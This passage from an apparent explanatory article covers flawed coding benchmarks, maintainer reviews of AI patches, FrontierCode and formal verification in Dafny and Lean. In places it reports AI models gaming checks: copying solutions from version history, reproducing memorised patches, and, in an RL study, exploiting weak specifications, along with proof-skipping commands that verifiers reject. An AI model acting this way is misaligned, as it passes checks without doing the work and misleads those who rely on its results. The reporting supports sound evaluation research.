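A benchmark score does not rule out runtime errors either. One of the rejected errors came from a task to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the client program of the PostgreSQL database. The new code puts the password into an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Python accepts only text there, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion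 passed. They would have failed at runtime if somebody had configured the password as the number 123456.

### Valid patches that stronger tests reject

According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the Django report did not mention passwords that are numbers. One could argue that any careful programmer would allow for them, or that the 25 patches met the report's requirements. This question often comes up with stronger tests, because their expected results come from one particular solution.

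Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that were tied to the reference patch. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The reference patch fixed this and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test then enforced that limit, which was not in the bug report. The researchers repaired or removed such tests before calculating the 19.78%. Without the 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041.

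The researchers describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. That share remains unknown. A further manual study sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with wrong logic and 35 with incomplete fixes, but it was designed to classify errors, and the team that ran it had also built the tests.

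An independent check of SWE-ABS was less favourable. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on three other benchmarks, where it rejected 248 passing attempts. Their audit agreed with only about half of these rejections.

TestJack tries to avoid false fails by using the request to decide what to test and the reference solution to check whether the expected result is right. An agent based on GPT-5.5 lists the requirements in the request, examines one attempt for possible violations and writes a test for each. It keeps a test only if the reference passes and the attempt fails. A second agent, which does not use the reference, then discards the test if the request did not call for the behaviour being tested. A requirement that the request leaves unstated counts only if at least half of the models usually meet it. This rule is sensible, but it excludes an obvious requirement if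 most models overlook it.

On SWE-bench Verified, this audit rejected 61 of 805 passing patches by GPT-5.6 Sol, or 7.6%. SWE-ABS rejected 20%, but its patches came from older models, so some of the difference may reflect better code from the newer model. Such counts also vary because it is often unclear whether a patch is wrong. PatchDiff compared 877 passing patches with the reference patches and found suspicious differences in 260. When people examined 77 of these, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. For the agents of 2024 and 2025, probably between 8% and 20% of passing patches were wrong. The lower figure is the share that failed the developers' own tests, and the higher is the share that SWE-ABS rejected.

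### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-ABS looked mainly for false passes. OpenAI also found many false fails in SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by having engineers screen the original SWE-bench tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced on 23 February 2026 that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them.

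In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests for the code checker Pylint loaded a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never gave that name, so a valid patch that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour beyond what the description covered. A developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems in a single change, and the task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

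OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so these percentages do not apply to all 500 tasks. But the flawed tasks in the sample alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, based on a manual check of 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved.

The second reason for retiring the benchmark was contamination, the presence of tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of reference patches or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django. A model that works only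 from the description would fail such a test, and strengthening the tests cannot remove the advantage of having memorized the answer.

OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew this advice on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents, with a human making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

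The flaws work in both directions:

| Flaw | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task does not mention | false fail |
| The description omits requirements that the tests check | false fail |
| The description points towards the wrong behaviour | false fail |
| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | false pass |

The engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the reviewing agents did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher, since neither group examined the tasks that the filter let through. On the same benchmark, Yao and colleagues rejected 29.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 751 passing patches.

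The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have weak tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. A high score may therefore reflect these problems as well as real ability, and it does not show whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches.

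OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. DeepSWE is one such benchmark, with 113 original tasks and hand-written tests that check what a program does, regardless of its internal structure. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's judge found these tests accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected right ones 1.1% of the time. Yao and colleagues reached a very different result, rejecting 43.5% of the 2,848 passing attempts they audited. In one rejected attempt, the agent had to produce a compressed file smaller than an earlier one. Its program cut off the end of the file, which made it unreadable, but the tests passed because they compared only the sizes.

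The two audits set different standards. Datacurve, which has an interest in its own benchmark, asked a model whether each patch solved the problem. Yao and colleagues searched for any violated requirement and supported each rejection with a test that anyone can rerun. Such a test is better evidence that the program misbehaves, but a model still decided whether the request required the behaviour being tested. Small changes in procedure can also greatly affect the results. A version of TestJack that reused tests from one attempt on all the others rejected 1,863 attempts on three benchmarks, and the full audit agreed with only 49.2% of those rejections.

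### Models as fault finders

Audits like these depend on a model's ability to find faults in code that is nearly right. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* (2026) tested this with 173 cases from 76 programming-contest problems, mostly of medium or high difficulty. The faulty programs worked on most inputs and failed on unusual ones. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had to recognise a faulty program, write a test that exposed the fault, and repair the program.

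When the models were told that the program was faulty, 86.4% of their test inputs followed the problem's rules, but only 61.3% of their tests exposed the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80%. Once a model had found an input that revealed the fault, it usually predicted the right output, so the main difficulty was working out where the program would go wrong. When the models first had to decide whether the program was faulty, they were right in 71.4% of cases. They both judged the program correctly and wrote a revealing test in just under half of cases.

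Tests did not reliably help with repair. On average, the models repaired fewer programs when they had a test than when they knew only that a fault existed, apparently because tests that missed the fault misled them. When the tests did expose the fault, the strongest models did better with tests they had written themselves. GPT-5.2 Codex's repair rate was 16.9 percentage points higher with its own tests than with supplied ones.

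Models do much better when they can compare a program with a correct one. In the SWE-ABS study, the models' votes on whether an altered patch behaved differently from the reference matched human judgments in 98 of 100 cases. A user who asks for new code has no reference, so results from benchmark audits may overstate how well a model would review that user's code. The models tested in *VIBEPASS* date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well find more faults.

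If a model finds a fault and provides a test that exposes it, an evaluator can rerun the test and compare the result with the specification, without trusting the model's judgment. A verdict that the code is correct gives the evaluator nothing to check. Suppose 20 of 100 passing programs are wrong, and a model finds the fault in half of those 20 without raising false alarms. Of the 90 programs the model clears, 10 are still wrong, or about 11%.

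## Judging whether a change does what the maintainers wanted

Tests and reviewing models mostly check a patch against a written request, but much of what maintainers want from a change appears in no request or test. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code base, receive each change as a pull request (a patch offered for review) and either merge it or ask for changes. They may expect the author to reuse an existing function instead of writing a second one, or to fix the same bug in a neighbouring function that the bug report didn't mention. One way to find out whether a patch meets such expectations is to have the maintainers review it.

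### Sending patches back to their projects

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests reject good patches.

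The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same set of tasks, all of which the projects had once merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. It put each one into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the original report, and removed stray debugging files that the agents had left. The maintainer accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to one they would merge.

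The review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request did not work on such old code, so METR told the maintainers the patches had passed a set of tests. Nobody had instructed the agents to write tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favours the AI patches.

### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to a merge, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. Most of the disagreement was therefore about final details, on which competent reviewers can differ.

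If maintainers turn down a third of the patches that their projects once wanted, a raw acceptance rate makes any author look worse than they are. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by the human one. For a model with 34% of its patches accepted:

> normalised rate = 0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50

This normalisation applies the earlier correction for wrong verdicts to maintainers' decisions instead of test results. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the true share of good patches is lower than the normalised rate.

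The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model's score in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### Half of the passing patches

METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected by the maintainers. The normalised acceptance rate was then on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). The five models together passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, so their normalised acceptance rate was about 32%. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

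The gap would still be about 17 points if the human acceptance rate were 54%, and about 30 points if it were 80%, so uncertainty about the baseline does not remove it. METR also repeated the calculation, counting a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to a merge. Most of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores again fell to about half of their test scores, so fussiness about details does not fully explain the gap.

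The assumption that every failed patch was invalid is weaker. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this changed little, but 27 tasks is a small sample, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject valid work, at least among tasks that a strong model kept failing.

METR also found that, across successive models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. It treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the calculation includes only models that led the field when they came out.

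### Faulty or merely unwelcome

A rejected patch may be wrong, or it may work and be written in a way the project does not want. METR's maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the reported problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is long-winded, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

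Some rejections had no recorded reason. The first two kinds are functional failures that the benchmark's tests missed. The third kind is not evidence that the program's results are wrong.

Separating test failures from quality problems changes how the models compare. Claude Opus 4's code worked more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although the acceptance rate hardly changed, because many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5 clearly had more trouble with quality. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches good enough to merge rose, and so did the number that passed the tests without solving the problem.

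Each rejection has a single main reason, so the categories are less precise than they appear. A maintainer who rejects a patch for its style may not have checked it carefully for bugs.

### What METR does not claim

Each model had one attempt and received no review comments, but human contributors usually revise a pull request that needs changes after reading the review. METR therefore does not present its result as an equal comparison of AI and people. It also does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems.

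The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025, so the 24 points do not apply to current tools. The changes were small (the human patches averaged about 17 lines), and all the AI patches came from one agent setup. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. If so, the 68% is too high, and the models' normalised scores are too low.

### Writing the maintainers' judgment down

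Four people can't review every new model, so for *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers turn their judgment into criteria that a program can apply repeatedly. The researchers' employer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. More than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects took part, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The first version had 150 tasks. Their descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's general rules for tests and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

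FrontierCode combines several kinds of check, each with its own blind spot.

| What the check covers | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | runs the maintainer's tests | faults on untested inputs |
| Behaviour, where many designs are valid | a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch, then the tests run | the model may loosen a test too far |
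| Old features, build and style rules | runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error | anything those commands ignore |
| The agent's own tests | runs them on the old code, where they must fail | a test may fail there for an irrelevant reason |
| Scope | limits which files the patch may touch, how many lines it may change and sometimes what kind of change it may make | a small change in the right file can be wrong |
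| Quality | a language model grades the patch against a written instruction | the model's judgment |

Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that do not check the change. Suppose the old code contains version C of the mean function, which divides by the length plus one, and the task is to repair it. A test that expects 3 for [2, 4] fails on the old code, as it should. A test that expects 0 for [−1, 1] passes, so it could not have revealed the bug. The check is weaker for new features because a new function does not exist in the old code, so any test that calls it fails there, whatever result the test expects.

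Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails a blocking criterion, which can include speed or scope as well as correct behaviour. Non-blocking criteria include readability. A patch that meets every blocking criterion passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Any other patch scores zero. For example, if correct behaviour has a weight of 5 and scope a weight of 2, both blocking, and readability has a non-blocking weight of 3, a patch that fails only on readability scores 70%. A patch that fails on either correct behaviour or scope scores zero.

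A model's average score is therefore not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. If 60% of a model's patches pass and those patches average 75%, the model scores 45%. A model also scores 45% if 45% of its patches are flawless and the rest fail. The pass rate, which Cognition reports separately, can never be lower than the score.

Each task's writer tested the criteria for gaps by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues say that their benchmark makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but in one place they count only false passes as errors and in another they count all wrong verdicts. Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot audit them as they audited SWE-bench.

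### The same output, rejected

One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to add a function `LOG_WARNING()` that prints a warning to the standard error stream, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. The function puts the word "warning:" in front, and the agent must use it for every warning in the project. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function:

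```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. The second breaks a blocking criterion and scores zero.

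The maintainer is right to send the patch back. The purpose of the task was to let somebody change where warnings go by editing one place. With this patch, if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The patch is nevertheless functionally correct, because it does what users need as the program stands, and the request did not mention messages of several lines, although one could argue that it covered them, since the second line is part of the warning.

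### From 13% to 49%

Lu and colleagues published the first results on 8 June 2026. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Soon afterwards, The Decoder reported a score of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, compared with the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

The next version, 1.1, gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online but allows other internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By October the best models scored above 50% on its main set of 100 tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced harder tasks from 55% more projects. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blocking criteria.

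| | Version 1.1, main set | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in its comparison.

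The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request leaves out but a careful developer would infer from it and the code. An example is fixing every instance of a bug when only one was reported. A patch that misses such a requirement has a functional fault, so unwritten requirements are not always a matter of taste. By contrast, a task that Cognition quotes from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, specifies in detail what the hidden tests will compare and how fast the program must be.

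The two leading models lost about ten points between the versions, and the others in the table lost 19 to 27. Thoroughness may explain part of this, but the tasks also grew larger, and extra blocking criteria lower scores by themselves, so the drop does not show that the code works less often. For example, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them in 60% of its patches when there are ten criteria and in 49% when there are 14.

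Cognition chooses the tasks and publishes the scores, but its commercial interest has not obviously affected the ranking. Its own model, SWE-2, came third among the models in the table on version 1.1 and fifth on version 2.0. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented the model as close to the best on version 1.1. The rankings are only limited reassurance, because Cognition's commercial interest extends beyond SWE-2. It also runs other companies' models inside Devin, as Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes.

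### Acceptable and correct

Maintainers reject some correct patches, as in the `LOG_WARNING()` task, and merge some wrong ones. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition's reviewers often found unhandled edge cases in merged solutions. In one of these solutions, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. The reference solution now differs from the change the project merged in 80% of the tasks, though some of the differences may not be fixes.

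The two kinds of disagreement pull the merge rate in opposite directions:

> merge rate = share correct − share correct but rejected + share wrong but merged

Suppose that 65 of 100 patches are correct, and the maintainers reject 25 of those and merge 10 of the wrong ones. The merge rate is 50%. In a less demanding project, 42 of 100 patches might be correct, and the maintainers might reject 2 of those and merge 10 wrong ones, which also gives a merge rate of 50%. The merge rate is below the share of correct patches in the first project and above it in the second, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on correctness. It measures acceptability, meaning whether the maintainers are willing to take on the change. Dividing it by a human baseline adjusts only for how strict the reviewers are, so the result still doesn't measure correctness. Faults that everyone overlooked are found only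 after the merge, if at all, and need to be counted separately.

### A form for reporting reviews

An evaluator can keep both kinds of information by recording why each patch failed. The figures here are invented and cover 100 AI patches and 50 human patches that the project had already merged.

| Outcome | AI patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fails valid tests | 20 | 0 |
| Passes, but does not do what the request asked | 8 | 1 |
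| Passes, but breaks other code | 4 | 1 |
| Passes, but misses an unstated requirement that affects results | 6 | 2 |
| **Functional failures** | **38** | **4** |
| Rejected only for design, scope, style or missing tests | 24 | 10 |
| Rejected, reason not recorded | 2 | 1 |
| Accepted | 36 | 35 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** |

The maintainers accepted 36% of the AI patches and 70% of the human ones, so the normalised rate is 51% (36/70). Reviewers and tests found a functional fault in 38% of the AI patches. Another 24% were rejected only because they needed tidier code, a smaller change or better tests, so the 36% acceptance rate understates how many AI patches worked. The remaining 2% were rejected without a stated reason, so we can't tell whether they worked.

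Reviewers should record every reason they find for rejecting a patch. If a patch is both wrong and badly written, the table should count it under the functional fault. For each functional rejection, reviewers should supply an input or a test that shows the failure, so that others can rerun it. A patch with no recorded functional fault may still have one, since a maintainer may have stopped reading at the first badly written line.

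## Proving that code meets its specification

Formal verification aims to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, not just the tested ones. A proof at SPARK's Silver level establishes only the absence of runtime errors. To prove functional correctness as well, somebody has to state in logic what the right result is.

### Contracts

Programmers usually state this as a contract. The precondition is what must be true when the code starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it finishes. Computer scientists write the claim that a piece of code *C* fulfils its contract as a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare:

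> {*P*} *C* {*Q*}

The triple means that if the precondition *P* is true before *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards. Here is a small example:

> {*x* ≥ 0} *y* := *x* + 1 {*y* ≥ 1}

We can check the triple by replacing *y* in the postcondition with *x* + 1, the value the code gives it. The result, *x* + 1 ≥ 1, simplifies to *x* ≥ 0, which is the precondition. This proves the triple for every *x* without testing any values.

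Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that does this kind of reasoning. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, explain that it marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. In slightly simplified Dafny, a contract for the mean function might be:

```
method Mean(a) returns (m)
    requires length(a) > 0
    ensures  m * length(a) == sum(a)
```

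This corresponds to specification 1 for the mean function, which covers only non-empty lists. If the code contains a loop, the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Version A, with its invariants, looks like this:

```
total := 0
i := 0
while i < length(a)
    invariant 0 <= i <= length(a)
    invariant total == sum of the first i numbers
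{
    total := total + a[i]
    i := i + 1
}
m := total / length(a)
```

The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, `i` and `total` are both 0. The sum of the first 0 numbers is 0, so the invariants are true.
2. If they are true before a pass, adding `a[i]` makes `total` the sum of the first `i + 1` numbers. Then `i` grows by one, so the invariants are true again.
3. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length, so `total` is the sum of the whole list. Dividing by the length gives `m`, so `m` times the length is the sum, as the postcondition requires.

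Version C fails at the third step because it divides by the length plus one. For [2, 4] it returns 2. Multiplying that by the length gives 4, but the sum is 6. Dafny would reject version C even though it passes a test on [−1, 1], because the proof has to hold for every list.

The contract accepts versions A and B, which differ only on the empty list. To express specification 2, the programmer would remove the precondition and require `m` to be 0 for an empty list. Dafny would then reject version A, since nothing rules out a division by zero. (The numbers here are exact, not floating-point.)

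### Code that never finishes

A Hoare triple guarantees a correct result only if the code finishes. This guarantee is called partial correctness. If the programmer forgets both lines inside the loop above, `i` and `total` stay at 0, the invariants remain true, and all three steps of the proof still succeed. The program then runs forever on a non-empty list, but it is partially correct because it never returns a wrong result.

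Total correctness also requires the program to finish. The proof for a loop uses a whole number that falls with every pass and cannot drop below zero. In the correct loop, that number is `length(a) - i`. In the faulty loop, `length(a) - i` never changes, so the proof fails. Dafny normally requires a termination proof of this kind, but the proof sets no limit on how long the program takes or how much memory it uses.

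### Contracts that wrong programs satisfy

A verifier compares the code only with its contract. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that should return the largest number in a list but whose postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0. A method that always returns 0 satisfies this, so the verifier accepts it, although the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. The postcondition is also too strict, because the largest number in a list of negative numbers is below 0.

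The mean function's specification can have the same problem. If the list contains only prices of zero or more, the postcondition `m >= 0` is true for versions A and C, and for a function that always returns 0. To detect a weak postcondition, an evaluator can test it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For [2, 4], the postcondition should accept 3 and reject 2, but `m >= 0` accepts both. The benchmark *VeriContest* automates this check under the name Post2Exe.

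An impossible precondition also makes a contract worthless. If the precondition requires a list to be both non-empty and shorter than one element, no input is permitted, so every program satisfies the contract.

Models can learn to exploit gaps in specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs exploited weak specifications instead of doing the intended task. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's errors. On the remaining tasks, training raised the share of accepted programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

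Verification languages also have commands that skip a proof. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a fact without proof, and in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Breen and colleagues' system rejects programs that use Dafny's proof-skipping commands or weaken the original contract. A second model then checks for subtler tricks, such as rewriting a condition so that it is always true.

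### How well AI writes verified code

Formal verification has been rare because it takes so much expert work. According to Tan, published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof for every line of code. Language models can now do much of this work, though their success depends heavily on what they are given.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models a formal specification and asked them to write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The models usually had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave routine logic to an automatic solver, whereas Lean requires models to write out more of the proof. The tasks also differ between the three sets, so language alone does not explain the gap.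 Adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly change the results. A manual check found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy.

These results date from September 2025. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues tested their agent, AxDafny, on two tasks. In the first, AxDafny was given a program and its contract and had to restore the missing invariants and other proof steps. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded in 725 of 782 cases (92.7%). Breen and colleagues say this is 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result, but Bursuc and colleagues had already reported 96% for what seems to be the same kind of task.

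In the second, AxDafny received a competition problem in ordinary language and a Dafny contract, and had to write both the code and the proof. With up to 20 rounds of feedback, it solved 56.4% of 250 problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in one attempt. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

Breen and colleagues then translated the verified solutions into Python and ran them on the competition's own tests. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. Another 83 exceeded the time limit and six exceeded the memory limit. The proofs had eliminated wrong answers, at least on these tests, but the contracts did not limit running time or memory use. The translation also caused part of the delay, since Dafny's sets and maps can be slow in Python.

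*P³* (2026) has an agent plan the program and its proof together. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) asks agents to make an existing program faster and prove that the new version always gives the same result as the original. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes the original results for the VeriContest benchmark. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tests agents on proofs from Lean verification projects.

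| Source and date | What the model received | What it had to produce | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, quoting results from May 2026 | Rust code and its specification | proof | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) |
| *P³*, August 2026 | Lean specification | code and proof | 74.6% of 189 tasks (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, October 2026 | a working Lean program | faster code and proof that it is equivalent | 156 of 189 programs |
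| *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, October 2026 | a Lean project with a missing proof | proof | 93 to 100 of 100 tasks for agents without task-specific tools |

The VeriContest figure shows how different the two skills can be, since GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for more than 90% of the same problems. Models also do much better inside a suitable agent. With the researchers' own tools added and reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 Lean tasks in Codex but only 67 to 70 in another agent, OpenCode. The researchers did not run the other 400 tasks in the benchmark.

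An existing program can serve as the specification for a faster version, which saves writing a new one, but the faster version will then also reproduce any faults in the original. Larger projects need specifications for many parts that work together, and *Vero* (2026) offers 43 such projects in Lean. If an agent proves that a specification is impossible to satisfy, the benchmark's maintainers can correct it. Such proofs can't show that a specification matches what people wanted, so people reviewed every specification by hand. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) uses a system to generate 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 Rust programs and then prove or refute each one. A successful proof shows that the program meets the candidate specification, which may still be trivial.

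### Three questions about a verified program

Most of these benchmarks supply the specification. Someone who asks a coding tool for a program in ordinary language usually has none, so the tool has to write that as well. Vempaty and colleagues argue that the word "verified" then covers three separate questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program have a postcondition that refers to the specification?
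3. Does the specification describe what the user asked for?

Vempaty and colleagues examined the first two questions by reproducing a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The table shows the results on three sets of Python problems, with ten attempts per problem.

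| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Passed the benchmark's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| *Share of the accepted programs:* | | | |
| Had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Had a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had no required result to compare them with. It still checked that the programs were well formed and would finish, which is closer to SPARK's Silver level than to a proof of correctness. Only 77.4% of the attempts passed the stricter HumanEval+ tests, so the verifier had accepted at least 355 programs that failed them, more than a fifth of the total.

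The verifier was working as designed. The example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition. Instead, it lists expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Reporting only the 99.1% would mislead readers about what the verifier had proved.

The last row of the table needs more caution because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a missing reference to the specification does not prove that a certificate is empty. For example, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` states the exact result without referring to anything else, so it would fail their check. A condition that is always true would pass if the specification file gave it a name. Only the programs with no postcondition clearly lack a proof that their results are correct.

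Their own pipeline, VCG, addresses the first two questions by construction. One agent writes the contract, another writes the code and a third works on the proof. VCG counts a component as verified only if Dafny accepts it and a postcondition refers to the specification. Vempaty and colleagues then ran the fully verified Rust programs on hidden tests:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
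|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

The study did not separate the possible causes of these failures. The most obvious is that the contracts did not match the problems, but a failure can also come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, a time limit or an error in the tests.

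On VeriContest, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the contract. For most of the others, the code was probably right, but the proof established something other than what the problem required. Across all attempts, VCG produced an acceptable contract, program and proof 7.8% of the time. The best previously published figure was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though under different conditions.

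### Two crashes in a program advertised as proved correct

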